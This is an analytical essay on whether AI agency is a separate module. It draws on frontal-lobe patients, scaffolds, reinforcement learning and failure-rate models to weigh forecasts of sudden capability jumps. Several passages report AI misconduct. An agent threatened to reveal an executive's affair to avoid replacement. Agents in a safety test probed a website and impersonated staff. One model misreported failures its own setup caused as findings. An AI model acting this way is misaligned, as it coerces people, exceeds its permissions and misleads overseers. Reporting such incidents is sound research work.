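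Office work often lacks the clear rules and definite end of a game. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders check the results against the requirements they would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested their successors. GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's general index of capability. None of the six models in the test reached the standard for an employee on any task.

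The tie on the index and the gap on real work are roughly what we would expect from the comparison with patients. If two people had the same IQ and one did much worse at running an office, a neuropsychologist might well suspect a problem with executive functions. But there are at least two other explanations.

One explanation is chance, because the October round used only 11 tasks. If the November round did too, and the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, the average gap would have a standard error of 30/√11, or about 9 points. A gap of 17 points would then be a little under two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The other explanation is that models with equal totals can have different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the earlier pair scored 166 and 164 on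 the general index, but GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics and Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. Two models with similar totals may differ on office work because it depends more on one model's strengths.

The mistakes give a better idea of what is missing. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. This is a failure of monitoring, because it didn't check whether its setup had caused the missing answers. In the November round, models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a similar shift on another set of 91 tasks.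 Weaker models missed files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details spread across several sources.

These are mostly failures of judgement and checking. R.P. knew how to get ready in the morning but didn't do it. The leading models, by contrast, do the work they are given, usually at once, but some of it isn't good enough. An agent that could describe a good experiment but never ran it would be a better match for the frontal lobe paradox.

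### Does a separate agentic factor exist?

If agency were a separate ability in language models, their scores on agent tests should rise and fall together in a way that scores on other tests don't explain. Researchers have looked for such patterns by treating each model as one test-taker and applying the factor analysis that psychologists use on people's scores.

Analyses of language models' benchmark scores nearly always find a general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis in which a general factor explained 65.6%. That analysis also found a second factor, but it covered reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

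These results are weaker evidence against an agentic factor than they seem. All five benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* measure knowledge, mathematics or short pieces of code, so they could not have revealed an agentic factor. Haznitrama and colleagues used ten benchmarks, but only two appear to have been agent tests, which is very few for estimating a separate factor. All ten had loadings above 0.76 on the general factor. A test with a loading of 0.76 shares 58% (0.76²) of its variance with that factor, so up to 42% of the variation in an agent test could come from something else. The general factor may also mostly reflect how new a model is and how much was spent training it, since newer models with more training tend to be better at everything.

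*APTBench* (2025) does argue for something like an agentic ability. It found that general benchmarks predicted agent scores poorly, while a few models, such as Kimi-K2 and GLM-4.5, did well on agent tests of several kinds. But it also notes that many models had reached similarly high scores on the general benchmarks, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. If two tests correlate at *r* across all models, and the sample has only a fraction *u* of the usual spread on one of them, the correlation becomes

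*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

With *r* = 0.8 and *u* = 0.25, this gives about 0.32. General ability could therefore explain most of the differences between agents and still look like a poor predictor.

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) analysed agents' actions rather than their scores. Two factors explained 78% of the variance in those actions. One reflected how much a model stated and revised plans, and the other how much it analysed each result before its next action. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked highest on planning, while GPT-5.1, o3 and o4-mini ranked lowest. These factors describe working styles. GPT-5.1 tended to read and execute without announcing a plan, or to plan once and then run long batches of commands, but neither habit shows that it couldn't plan. Frontal patients also show that stating a plan is different from following it.

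The source of differences in performance matters more for Tian's proposal. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) compared agents in eight scientific environments and found that the choice of model explained more of the variation than the choice of scaffold. The paper compared only two types of agent, so a scaffold with a much better executive layer might matter more. Still, if control came mainly from the scaffold, changing the scaffold should have affected performance more than changing the model.

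### Plans inside the network

Behaviour can't show whether a model plans ahead or only produces one plausible word after another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside Claude 3.5 Haiku while it wrote rhyming couplets. Their method breaks the network's activity into features, patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable ideas. The first line of one couplet ended with "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and it then wrote a line ending with "rabbit".

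When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green". The feature therefore helped to choose the words before the rhyme. This is planning in a modest sense, because the model represented the end of the line first and then found a way to reach it.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model without a distinct executive layer can't plan. Nobody built a planning part into Claude 3.5 Haiku. The features represented particular words and did not form a separate planner, and the same network that held the plan wrote the line. Botvinick and Plaut's coffee-making network also kept track of its drink without a separate part to do so.

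A rhyme is only a few words away, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model represents a goal across a day's work. It also can't show that pretraining alone is enough, because Claude 3.5 Haiku had received further training. In longer tasks, much of the plan may exist only as text that the agent writes for itself and rereads later. Such a plan is easy to locate and remove, but it is more like R.P.'s checklist than a part of her brain.

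### Where the comparison breaks down

R.P. had to keep her goal in mind while she did other things, but an agent's goal usually stays in its context, the text the model processes each time it produces a token. The models in Ye's test had contexts of 500,000 to a million tokens, so the original instructions were still there at turn 90. When the record of a task no longer fits in the context, the scaffold has to shorten it, and a careless summary may leave out the goal. The agent will then fail because it no longer has the instruction, whereas people with goal neglect can still repeat theirs.

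R.P. also had a normal memory, unlike language models. A model's parameters ordinarily stay the same after training, so it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless software saves notes and supplies them again. In this respect it is more like HM, whose damage was in the temporal lobes. A person with HM's condition would do badly in an office job, but it would be misleading to blame a lack of agency.

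A chatbot's lack of initiative looks most like LD's condition, since he rarely spoke or acted unless prompted. But his injury had weakened whatever normally starts an action, whereas a chatbot is idle because its software runs the model only when a message arrives, and a timer could send those messages. Prompts also help patients like LD only partly and briefly, while an agent run in a loop can continue until it finishes or someone stops it.

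Some agents now fail to stop when they should. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists three incidents from October 2026 in which agents taking part in another organisation's safety test probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. In an Anthropic experiment that Mumford describes, a model working as an office assistant read planted emails showing that an executive intended to replace it and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair if he went ahead with replacing it.

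Frontal patients can be persistent too, but when they perseverate, they repeat an action that no longer serves any purpose. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did something like this when it kept calling tools that had failed. The office assistant, by contrast, noticed an obstacle, found an unusual way around it and acted without anyone telling it to, so its problem was not a lack of initiative or planning.

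## How language models were made to act, and what had to change

A language model on its own only produces text. The office assistant in Anthropic's experiment could threaten an executive because software around the model turned some of its text into emails. Developers have used scaffolds and reinforcement learning to make models act, and now usually combine the two. If agency is a separate part that is easy to add, as premises 2 and 3 hold, scaffolds alone should have made models much better at acting.

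### The loop, and why AutoGPT disappointed

The standard loop, called ReAct, is simpler than AutoGPT's. The model writes its reasoning and a request, the software carries out the request and adds the result to a record, and the model reads that record before its next request. The model proposes each action, but the software determines which tools are available, what form a request must take, what stays in the record and when to end an unfinished run.

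AutoGPT, which generated sub-goals automatically and saved notes, appeared at the end of March 2023. In *You Shouldn’t Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why*, Chatterjee reported that many developers found it unsuitable for real products. *GAIA* (2023) introduced a test for general assistants, with questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. It called AutoGPT's results disappointing. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) lists the scores by level of difficulty.

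| | Easiest | Middle | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.7% | 1.9% | 0% |
| GPT-4 in AutoGPT | 15.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with tools that a person chose | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |

The loop helped a little with the easiest questions and not at all with the others. GPT-4 did much better when a person chose its tools for each question, which suggests it had some ability it couldn't use by itself. But choosing the right tool also reveals part of the method, so the gain didn't come only from better control. GPT-4 still scored zero on the hardest questions, even with this help.

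### Six modules built from one model

The psychologist Ida Momennejad and her colleagues noticed a pattern in language models that looks very much like the frontal lobe paradox. When they asked models to plan a route through a set of rooms, the models often moved between rooms that weren't connected. Yet the same models could identify these moves as invalid when asked about them separately.

In *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023) tried to fix this with a scaffold called the Modular Agentic Planner. Each of its six modules is the same language model with different instructions and up to three worked examples. The paper compares five of the modules to parts of the prefrontal cortex.

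| Module | Job | Similar brain region |
|---|---|---|
| TaskDecomposer | Sets an intermediate goal | Front of the prefrontal cortex |
| Actor | Proposes possible moves | None given |
| Monitor | Rejects invalid moves and explains why | Anterior cingulate |
| Predictor | Works out what a move would lead to | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Evaluator | Estimates how many moves would remain | Orbitofrontal cortex |
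| Orchestrator | Decides whether the goal has been reached | Front of the prefrontal cortex |

One of their tests was a text version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks of different sizes between three pegs. The TaskDecomposer sets a halfway position to aim for. The Actor proposes several moves, and the Monitor sends back any that break a rule. The Predictor and Evaluator then look ahead, usually two moves deep, and the planner chooses the move that leads to the most promising position. If the Actor proposes two moves at each stage, the planner has to examine 2 + 4 = 6 future positions before making one move, so the method requires a lot of computation.

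With GPT-4 in every module, the planner solved nearly seven times as many three-disk puzzles as GPT-4 did when simply asked for a solution, and it made no invalid moves. Mondal and colleagues then removed one component at a time. Without the Monitor, 31% of moves were invalid. Removing the look-ahead search or the TaskDecomposer caused no invalid moves, but the planner solved fewer puzzles. Here, removing a part does show what it adds, because GPT-4's parameters stayed the same and no other part could adapt.

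This is some of the best evidence that better control can bring out capability a model already has. GPT-4 could already recognise an invalid move, and the Monitor made it check. But the gains were limited. On a benchmark about moving goods by truck and aeroplane, the planner solved 24% of problems, while GPT-4 reasoning step by step solved 17%. The researchers also wrote instructions for each task, so they supplied part of the control. And since all six modules were GPT-4, the executive layer was no more capable than the model it was supposed to direct.

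### One model in several scaffolds

Newer models make it possible to test whether this kind of structure still helps. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) gave five models the same questions in three scaffolds: ReAct, one in which the model wrote a complete plan before carrying it out, and one with a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. On questions of middle difficulty, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points, excluding runs affected by a software fault, but changed GPT-5.5's by only 6 points.

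Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, but the most capable Claude model gained the most on these questions. The planner, actor and rater beat ReAct with the Claude models but not with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because the ReAct scaffold had different tools. Starace also turned off the models' extended reasoning, so the more elaborate scaffolds may have supplied planning that the models would normally do themselves.

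Studies of programming have found smaller effects. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that changing the scaffold changed the same model's success rate by 0 to 8 points, although the tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. A critical essay, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argued that much of the recent improvement in real-world capability came from two commercial scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex. But when METR, which evaluates AI models, tested both in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), neither clearly beat the general-purpose scaffolds it normally uses. Claude Code beat a simple ReAct loop in 50.7% of resampled comparisons, almost exactly what chance would produce. However, METR's agents worked without a user, and these products may help more when a person regularly checks the work.

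Whether the model or the scaffold matters more depends largely on which models one compares. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that six leading models using the same scaffold differed by only 4.9 points on a programming benchmark, while one model's scores varied by more than that between scaffolds. But those six models were competitors at a similar level, and the model makes a much larger difference across generations. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of code, solved 52.8% of its programming tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 solved only slightly more, 77.6%, with a far more elaborate scaffold.

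So the loop does take little work to build, as premise 3 requires. But the same loop became much more useful when developers put a better model in it, which is harder to explain if the loop was the missing part.

### The join between the model and its software

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* offers an explanation for why a scaffold can matter a lot in one test and little in another. The title refers to Descartes's division between mind and body. A model trained to predict text is on one side of the cut, and software on the other side handles memory, permissions, stopping and retrying. The two sides can exchange only what fits in text or some other fixed format.

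This creates a bottleneck. In a brain, the systems that select actions have continuous access to signals about confidence, effort and error. Suppose, by contrast, that a language-model agent is only 60% sure it has opened the right file. The software can use that doubt to decide whether to check again only if the model writes the doubt down and an engineer has planned for it. Small changes to the format can also alter an agent's behaviour, even when the task stays the same.

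The argument partly supports the forecast of a sudden jump. If a badly designed interface makes a model look less capable than it is, a seemingly minor repair could suddenly let it do much more. But the jump would come from removing an obstacle rather than adding a missing executive part. Separating the model from action also has advantages. Human writing contains the results of people's planning and correction, so a model can learn a great deal about how to act before it acts. Engineers can also log, restrict or block what passes through the interface.

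*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that developers will move more control into the model as they train it on actions and their results. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives a small example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early when its context was nearly full, so Anthropic's engineers made the scaffold reset the context. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had the problem, so the resets became "dead weight" within one generation of models.

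### Training a model on its own attempts

Reinforcement learning is the main way of moving control into the model. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used it to train a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions by searching a collection of paragraphs. To find the nationality of a film's director, for instance, the model first had to find out who the director was and then search for that person.

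1. The model makes eight separate attempts at the same question. In each one it can search up to five times, reading each result before it decides what to do next.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Nobody marks the individual searches.
3. The training procedure compares each reward with the average for the group. It makes the choices in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.
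4. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its original behaviour, and the process repeats with other questions.

In the usual form of this method, the weight that attempt *i* receives is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. At a 1% success rate, the chance is about 8%, and at 0.1% it is under 1%. This kind of training therefore needs a model that can already do the task occasionally.

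Long tasks make this harder. Tian and colleagues say that autonomous tasks commonly take 50 to 100 actions. If the only reward comes at the end, an agent that performs 99 actions well and then makes one fatal mistake gets the same reward as one that does nothing useful. Developers can give partial rewards along the way, but then they have to decide what counts as progress.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

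Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model anything new. If it mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, that would support the idea that models have unused capability, but not the idea that the missing part is small or easy to add.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with their starting models on physics and mathematics problems. Yang divided the gains into three parts: finishing before the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the original model had got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any set of problems, after subtracting problems that only the original model could solve. Many of those successes were probably luck. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, about five held up when Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions.

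*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found something similar with 29 school mathematics problems that a model solved only after training. The original model solved all 29 when it had 64 tries at each. But in a longer run of 2,000 further training steps, accuracy rose from 30% to 41%, which the study counts as a modest but real improvement in reasoning.

These results are for single answers to mathematical and scientific questions, and may not hold for acting. Zhai and colleagues gave their search agent 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that needed two linked searches. The agent could solve 77 of them before training and 81 after, gaining five and losing one. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time. With the questions that needed two unrelated searches included, the agent gained ten and lost two, and a split at least that uneven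 would happen by chance about 4% of the time. So training probably expanded what the agent could do, but not by much.

Zhai and colleagues got a clearer result when they trained another copy of the model to imitate expert solutions to the same questions. The number of linked-search questions it could solve fell to 73. The agent that had learned from its own attempts solved nine of these questions that the imitator couldn't, while the imitator solved only one that the other agent couldn't. Most of the improvement was in how the agent used the information it found, not in what it searched for, which is closer to better reasoning than to a separate skill of taking action.

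*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can create new abilities by making the steps within a solution more reliable. This is plausible because gains on each step compound. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time will complete the task about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 90%, it will complete the task about 35% of the time. The model could already do each step, but completing the whole task is in practice a new ability. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the debate, similarly concludes that training makes a model more consistent where it already succeeds and may add new behaviour near the limit of its ability.

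The two sides therefore disagree less about agents than they seem to. For someone who wants a job done, a model that could succeed in principle but fails 999 times out of 1,000 doesn't yet have the ability.

### How much of the model changes

If agency were a compact part, training might add it in one place or change only a few decisions. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested the second possibility on 120 difficult competition problems. Training had raised a small model's success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the untrained model write the answers, but used the trained model's next token whenever the two models preferred different ones. This replaced only about 4% of tokens but raised the success rate to 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain from training.

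The trained model often began its answers with "Alright", and making the untrained model start with the same word achieved some of the gain, raising its success rate to 13.2%. But inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the trained model's later choices.

The whole trained model had to run at every step to identify where its output differed and what to write instead, so the result does not mean that 4% of the model was responsible. A few decisions can depend on a lot of knowledge, as when a chess coach suggests only three moves in a game.

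The same result was also hard to get without the trained model. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) presents the view that training mostly shifts probability towards reasoning the original model already favours, so a better way of sampling its answers could replace training. Zhang and colleagues found that one such method helped with easier problems but brought no consistent gain on difficult ones. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, injecting part of what training had changed directly into the original model recovered only a small fraction of the gain.

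Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found reinforcement learning to have a sparse effect on a model's parameters. Zhai and colleagues kept their model's original parameters fixed and trained a much smaller set of additional numbers, called a LoRA adapter. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 parameters, such an adapter might consist of two tables of 4,000 by 16, which contain 128,000 numbers instead of 16 million, or less than 1%. An engineer can restore the original model by switching the adapter off.

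In this respect, the search agent's trained behaviour was compact and removable. But an adapter is a set of corrections to one model's parameters, so it would be meaningless in an unrelated model.

### Changing who chooses the experiments

Another way to look for a separate part is to vary the model that makes the decisions while a fixed agent does the rest. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this with eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. The model under test chose experiments and interpreted the results, while Claude Opus 4.8 always wrote the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing time on a single chip, and 24 human experts worked under the same conditions.

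They measured how efficiently a model used its computing time:

compute multiplier = time the best expert needed to reach a score / time the model needed to reach it

A model has a multiplier of 2 if it achieves in 20 hours what took the expert 40. GPT-4's estimated multiplier was 0.03, and Claude Opus 5.5's was 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-4 chose poorly even with a skilled programmer to carry out its ideas and a somewhat simplified scaffold, so giving it a way to act did not make it a good researcher.

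The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 3 months after December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results, regardless of how long they took, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. The recent acceleration was therefore in how quickly the models found good solutions.

TasteVal also provides a rough test of the bottleneck argument, because the model choosing the experiments saw only reports and measurements, not the code. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs as a single agent, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when the jobs were split. Given the uncertainty, the split could have reduced efficiency by as much as 31%, but a severe bottleneck is unlikely. However, both agents in the split setup were language models, which may understand each other's text better than ordinary software does.

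Some of the control still came from outside the models. In the normal version of the tasks, a program scored each solution, so the models didn't have to judge their own progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores and the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. The human experts had not done this harder version, so the lower figure doesn't compare the model with people working under the same conditions.

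Jaffe and Sherburn changed the scaffold so that Opus 5.0 could not go idle between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It then showed better habits, often predicting results in advance and listing conditions for abandoning an experiment, without anyone having to build a separate part for this. The multiplier rose by an estimated 38%, but the confidence interval included zero improvement.

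### How far the added agency is a module

The forecast requires a module that is compact, works when moved to another model, and is useful without an improvement in general ability. Scaffolds are clearly compact, and an adapter can be too.

A scaffold is easy to move to another model, but it doesn't reliably help the new model. The Modular Agentic Planner did work with a smaller model, Llama3-70B, and together they did better on the Tower of Hanoi than GPT-4 prompted with examples. But *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks and found that one of them tied for best with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and was second worst with Claude Haiku 4.5. Fifteen tasks is a very small sample, but *AgencyBench* (2026) also found that performance depended on how well the model and scaffold matched. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 20.5% higher in its own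 developer's scaffold than in a general one. Two models from other companies also improved in that scaffold, possibly because their developers had trained them to work with it. If so, part of the scaffold's apparent portability would come from the models' parameters.

The condition about general ability is the hardest to meet. Tian and colleagues point to a 4-billion-parameter model that searches for information about as well as the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, so a small model can be a capable agent in a narrow area. But they acknowledge that small models remain well behind on open-ended scientific reasoning and on programming tasks with vague requirements. A forecaster would most want to know how adding agency affects performance on these tasks, where an agent has to decide for itself what counts as a good next step.

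## What each view predicts about sudden jumps

The four views of control are theories about brains, so they support forecasts about AI only if artificial agents work in a similar way. They also describe only how control is organised, while forecasting a sudden jump requires an estimate of how quickly engineers could develop it. Even if agency is a separate part of the mind, it will not cause a sudden jump in AI if engineers take ten years to perfect it.

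### Four routes to a capable agent

If control is a separate system, a language model might have everything it needs except that system. Adding it would bring a large, sudden gain if it were easy to build and worked with what the model had already learned. Until then, the model should do well on tests of knowledge and reasoning but badly on work it has to organise for itself, and more of the usual training should do little to close the gap.

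If control is fluid intelligence, an agent's success at unfamiliar tasks should rise along with its ability to solve new problems. Little capability would go unused, because a model that reasoned well would already use that reasoning to organise its work. Agency could still jump, but scores on reasoning tests should jump at the same time. This prediction probably holds only approximately, since patients did worse on the Hotel task than healthy people with the same fluid intelligence.

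If control is several processes, progress could stall for a long time and then leap. Suppose a task needs initiative, goal maintenance, planning and monitoring, and each works with some probability, independently of the others. Then

chance of success = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄

With three processes at 0.95 and one at 0.10, the agent succeeds 9% of the time. Raising the weak one to 0.95 increases this to 81%. Before that, improving the other three from 0.80 to 0.95 would only have raised the success rate from 5% to 9%, which would look like a plateau.

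If all four processes instead rise together from 0.60 to 0.95, the success rate climbs from 13% to 81% with no plateau. But the two routes look similar.

| Weak process (the other three at 0.95) | Success | All four processes | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9% | 0.60 | 13% |
| 0.30 | 26% | 0.70 | 24% |
| 0.50 | 43% | 0.80 | 41% |
| 0.70 | 60% | 0.90 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 81% | 0.95 | 81% |

Repairing the weak process halfway already gives roughly half the benefit, so multiplying the probabilities doesn't produce a jump by itself. The repair also has to happen quickly. Success jumps if one new model raises the weak process's probability from 0.10 to 0.95, but it rises by only a little over one percentage point a month if the same repair takes five years of steady work.

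If control is spread across the whole system, improving any single process should have little effect. An agent that needs ten ordinary processes, each working 90% of the time, succeeds on 35% of tasks, and perfecting one of the ten raises this only to 39%. Gains should therefore be gradual if the processes improve one at a time. But a better training method might improve all ten at once. Raising each from 90% to 99% would increase the success rate from 35% to 90% without adding a new part.

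### Small improvements and long tasks

Long tasks can make a small improvement look like a jump. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing *n* steps is *pⁿ*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the length at which success falls to a chosen level *s*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

With *s* at one half, 99% reliability per step gives a length of 69 steps, and 99.9% gives 693. Hardly anyone would notice this 0.9-percentage-point improvement on a single-step test, but it raises success on a 200-step task from 13% to 82%.

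The formula doesn't depend on why a step fails, so someone who saw only the results on the long task couldn't tell whether developers had added a missing part. The agent might have become better at keeping its goal in mind, or just better at reading error messages.

The same reasoning shows how much a perfect controller could add. Small failure rates roughly add up, so if control fails with probability *c* at each step and everything else fails with probability *e*,

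*H* ≈ 0.69 / (*c* + *e*)

If *c* is the rate of control failures and *e* is the rate of all other failures, removing every control failure multiplies the length of task an agent can handle by (*c* + *e*) / *e*. If control causes half of all failures, the agent can then handle tasks twice as long. A tenfold gain would require control to cause 90% of failures. Forecasters who expect a very large jump from adding agency therefore need to believe that control causes nearly all of today's models' failures.

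Whether a tenfold gain counts as sudden depends on the trend. METR estimated in 2025 that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes 23 months, so an agent that went from 99% to 99.9% per-step reliability over two years would only be keeping pace with the trend. Sinha's group point out that each doubling in task length needs a smaller gain in per-step reliability than the last. Going from 64 steps to 128 requires raising reliability from 98.9% to 99.5%, and going from 128 to 256 requires only another 0.3 percentage points.

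The formula assumes that reliability stays constant and that agents never correct their mistakes. To see what happens in practice, Sinha and colleagues gave models a task that needed almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt listed common words, each with a number. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of those answering without extended reasoning, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

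The models also became less reliable as the task went on. When the researchers planted wrong totals earlier in the conversation, the models made more mistakes later. Larger models had this problem too, but models that reasoned before answering did not. Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not do four additions when it had to answer directly, while R1, its reasoning version, could do more than 100.

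This is a large gain in carrying out a plan, and it came without a separate executive layer. But the task was only adding numbers, and the researchers supplied the plan. An agent that can keep a running total for 100 steps may still choose the wrong thing to add up.

### Ord's half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the idea of a constant failure rate to METR's time horizons. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has about the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of the time a skilled person would need. If *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

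*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task, which explains how it could manage the first but not the second.

Ord thought the pattern suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which have to succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He presented the pattern as a rough regularity in one set of tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and said nobody knew whether it held elsewhere.

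Ord's model predicts that an agent will succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon, 99% of the time on tasks about one seventieth as long, and 99.9% of the time on tasks about one seven-hundredth as long. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so real agents were somewhat less reliable on short tasks than the model predicts. But the two horizons had almost the same doubling time, 204 and 207 days. The model explains this well, because halving the failure rate doubles the horizon at every level of reliability.

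People did not fit the model either. Their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%. This may be because people are better at correcting mistakes, but Ord also noted that it could result from combining data from people of different ability. On the longest tasks, most of the successes would come from the most able people, so the average would fall more slowly than any one person's success rate.

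In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate. Another researcher had fitted a more flexible curve,

*S*(*t*) = e^(−(*t*/*m*)^*k*)

where *m* sets the time scale. If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if *k* is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Every AI model had a *k* below 1, mostly around 0.6, and people had a *k* of about 0.37. The difference matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the horizon. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the two curves give these results.

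| | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | Falling rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Longest task with 80% success | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Success on a two-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on a four-hour task | 6% | 20% |

METR's own curve fitted slightly better still, and its 99% horizon is about 20 times longer than the flexible curve's, so Ord calls these high-reliability horizons "deeply uncertain". This uncertainty is a problem for any forecast that agents will soon replace employees, because much useful work needs such high reliability.

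Ord also observed that *k* had changed little as models improved. Nearly all the progress came from a lower failure rate throughout the task. If developers had added a working monitor that let agents recover from mistakes, we might expect *k* to have moved towards the human value. The small change in *k* looks like evidence against a newly added part, but only if *k* describes what happens within a task.

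Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curve alone can't establish this. METR's long tasks are different tasks from its short ones, so a curve fitted to all of them mixes changes within a task with differences between tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on half of all tasks and 15 minutes on the other half. It then succeeds on 45% of one-hour tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate would have predicted 20% on the two-hour tasks, so the failure rate seems to decline, although it is constant within every task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original essay.

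Running an agent several times on the same task can help separate the two effects. If tasks differ greatly in difficulty, the agent will tend to succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. Zhao used this information from METR's data and found no evidence that failure rates fall within tasks. For the leading models in METR's older data set, the results suggested that the rate doesn't fall on average and may rise. In the newer data set, the same was true of three of the five leading models for which the strictest comparison was possible.

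This result also depends on the assumption that the first steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this by giving a model chains of simple calculations. The model got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task was 24 steps long, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. Most of the difference seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model also did worse on those steps in the longer task, although the longer lists accounted for only about half of its decline.

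The experiment used two fairly small open models and an artificial task, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in real work. But it does mean that we can't reliably predict an agent's success on long tasks by putting its reliability on short tasks into the formula. An agent with 99% reliability per step on a ten-step task may succeed less than half the time on a 69-step task, where the formula predicts 50%. Ord's model is still a useful baseline, but we can't tell from either his original curve or the revised one which process fails.

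### A separate part need not be quick to add

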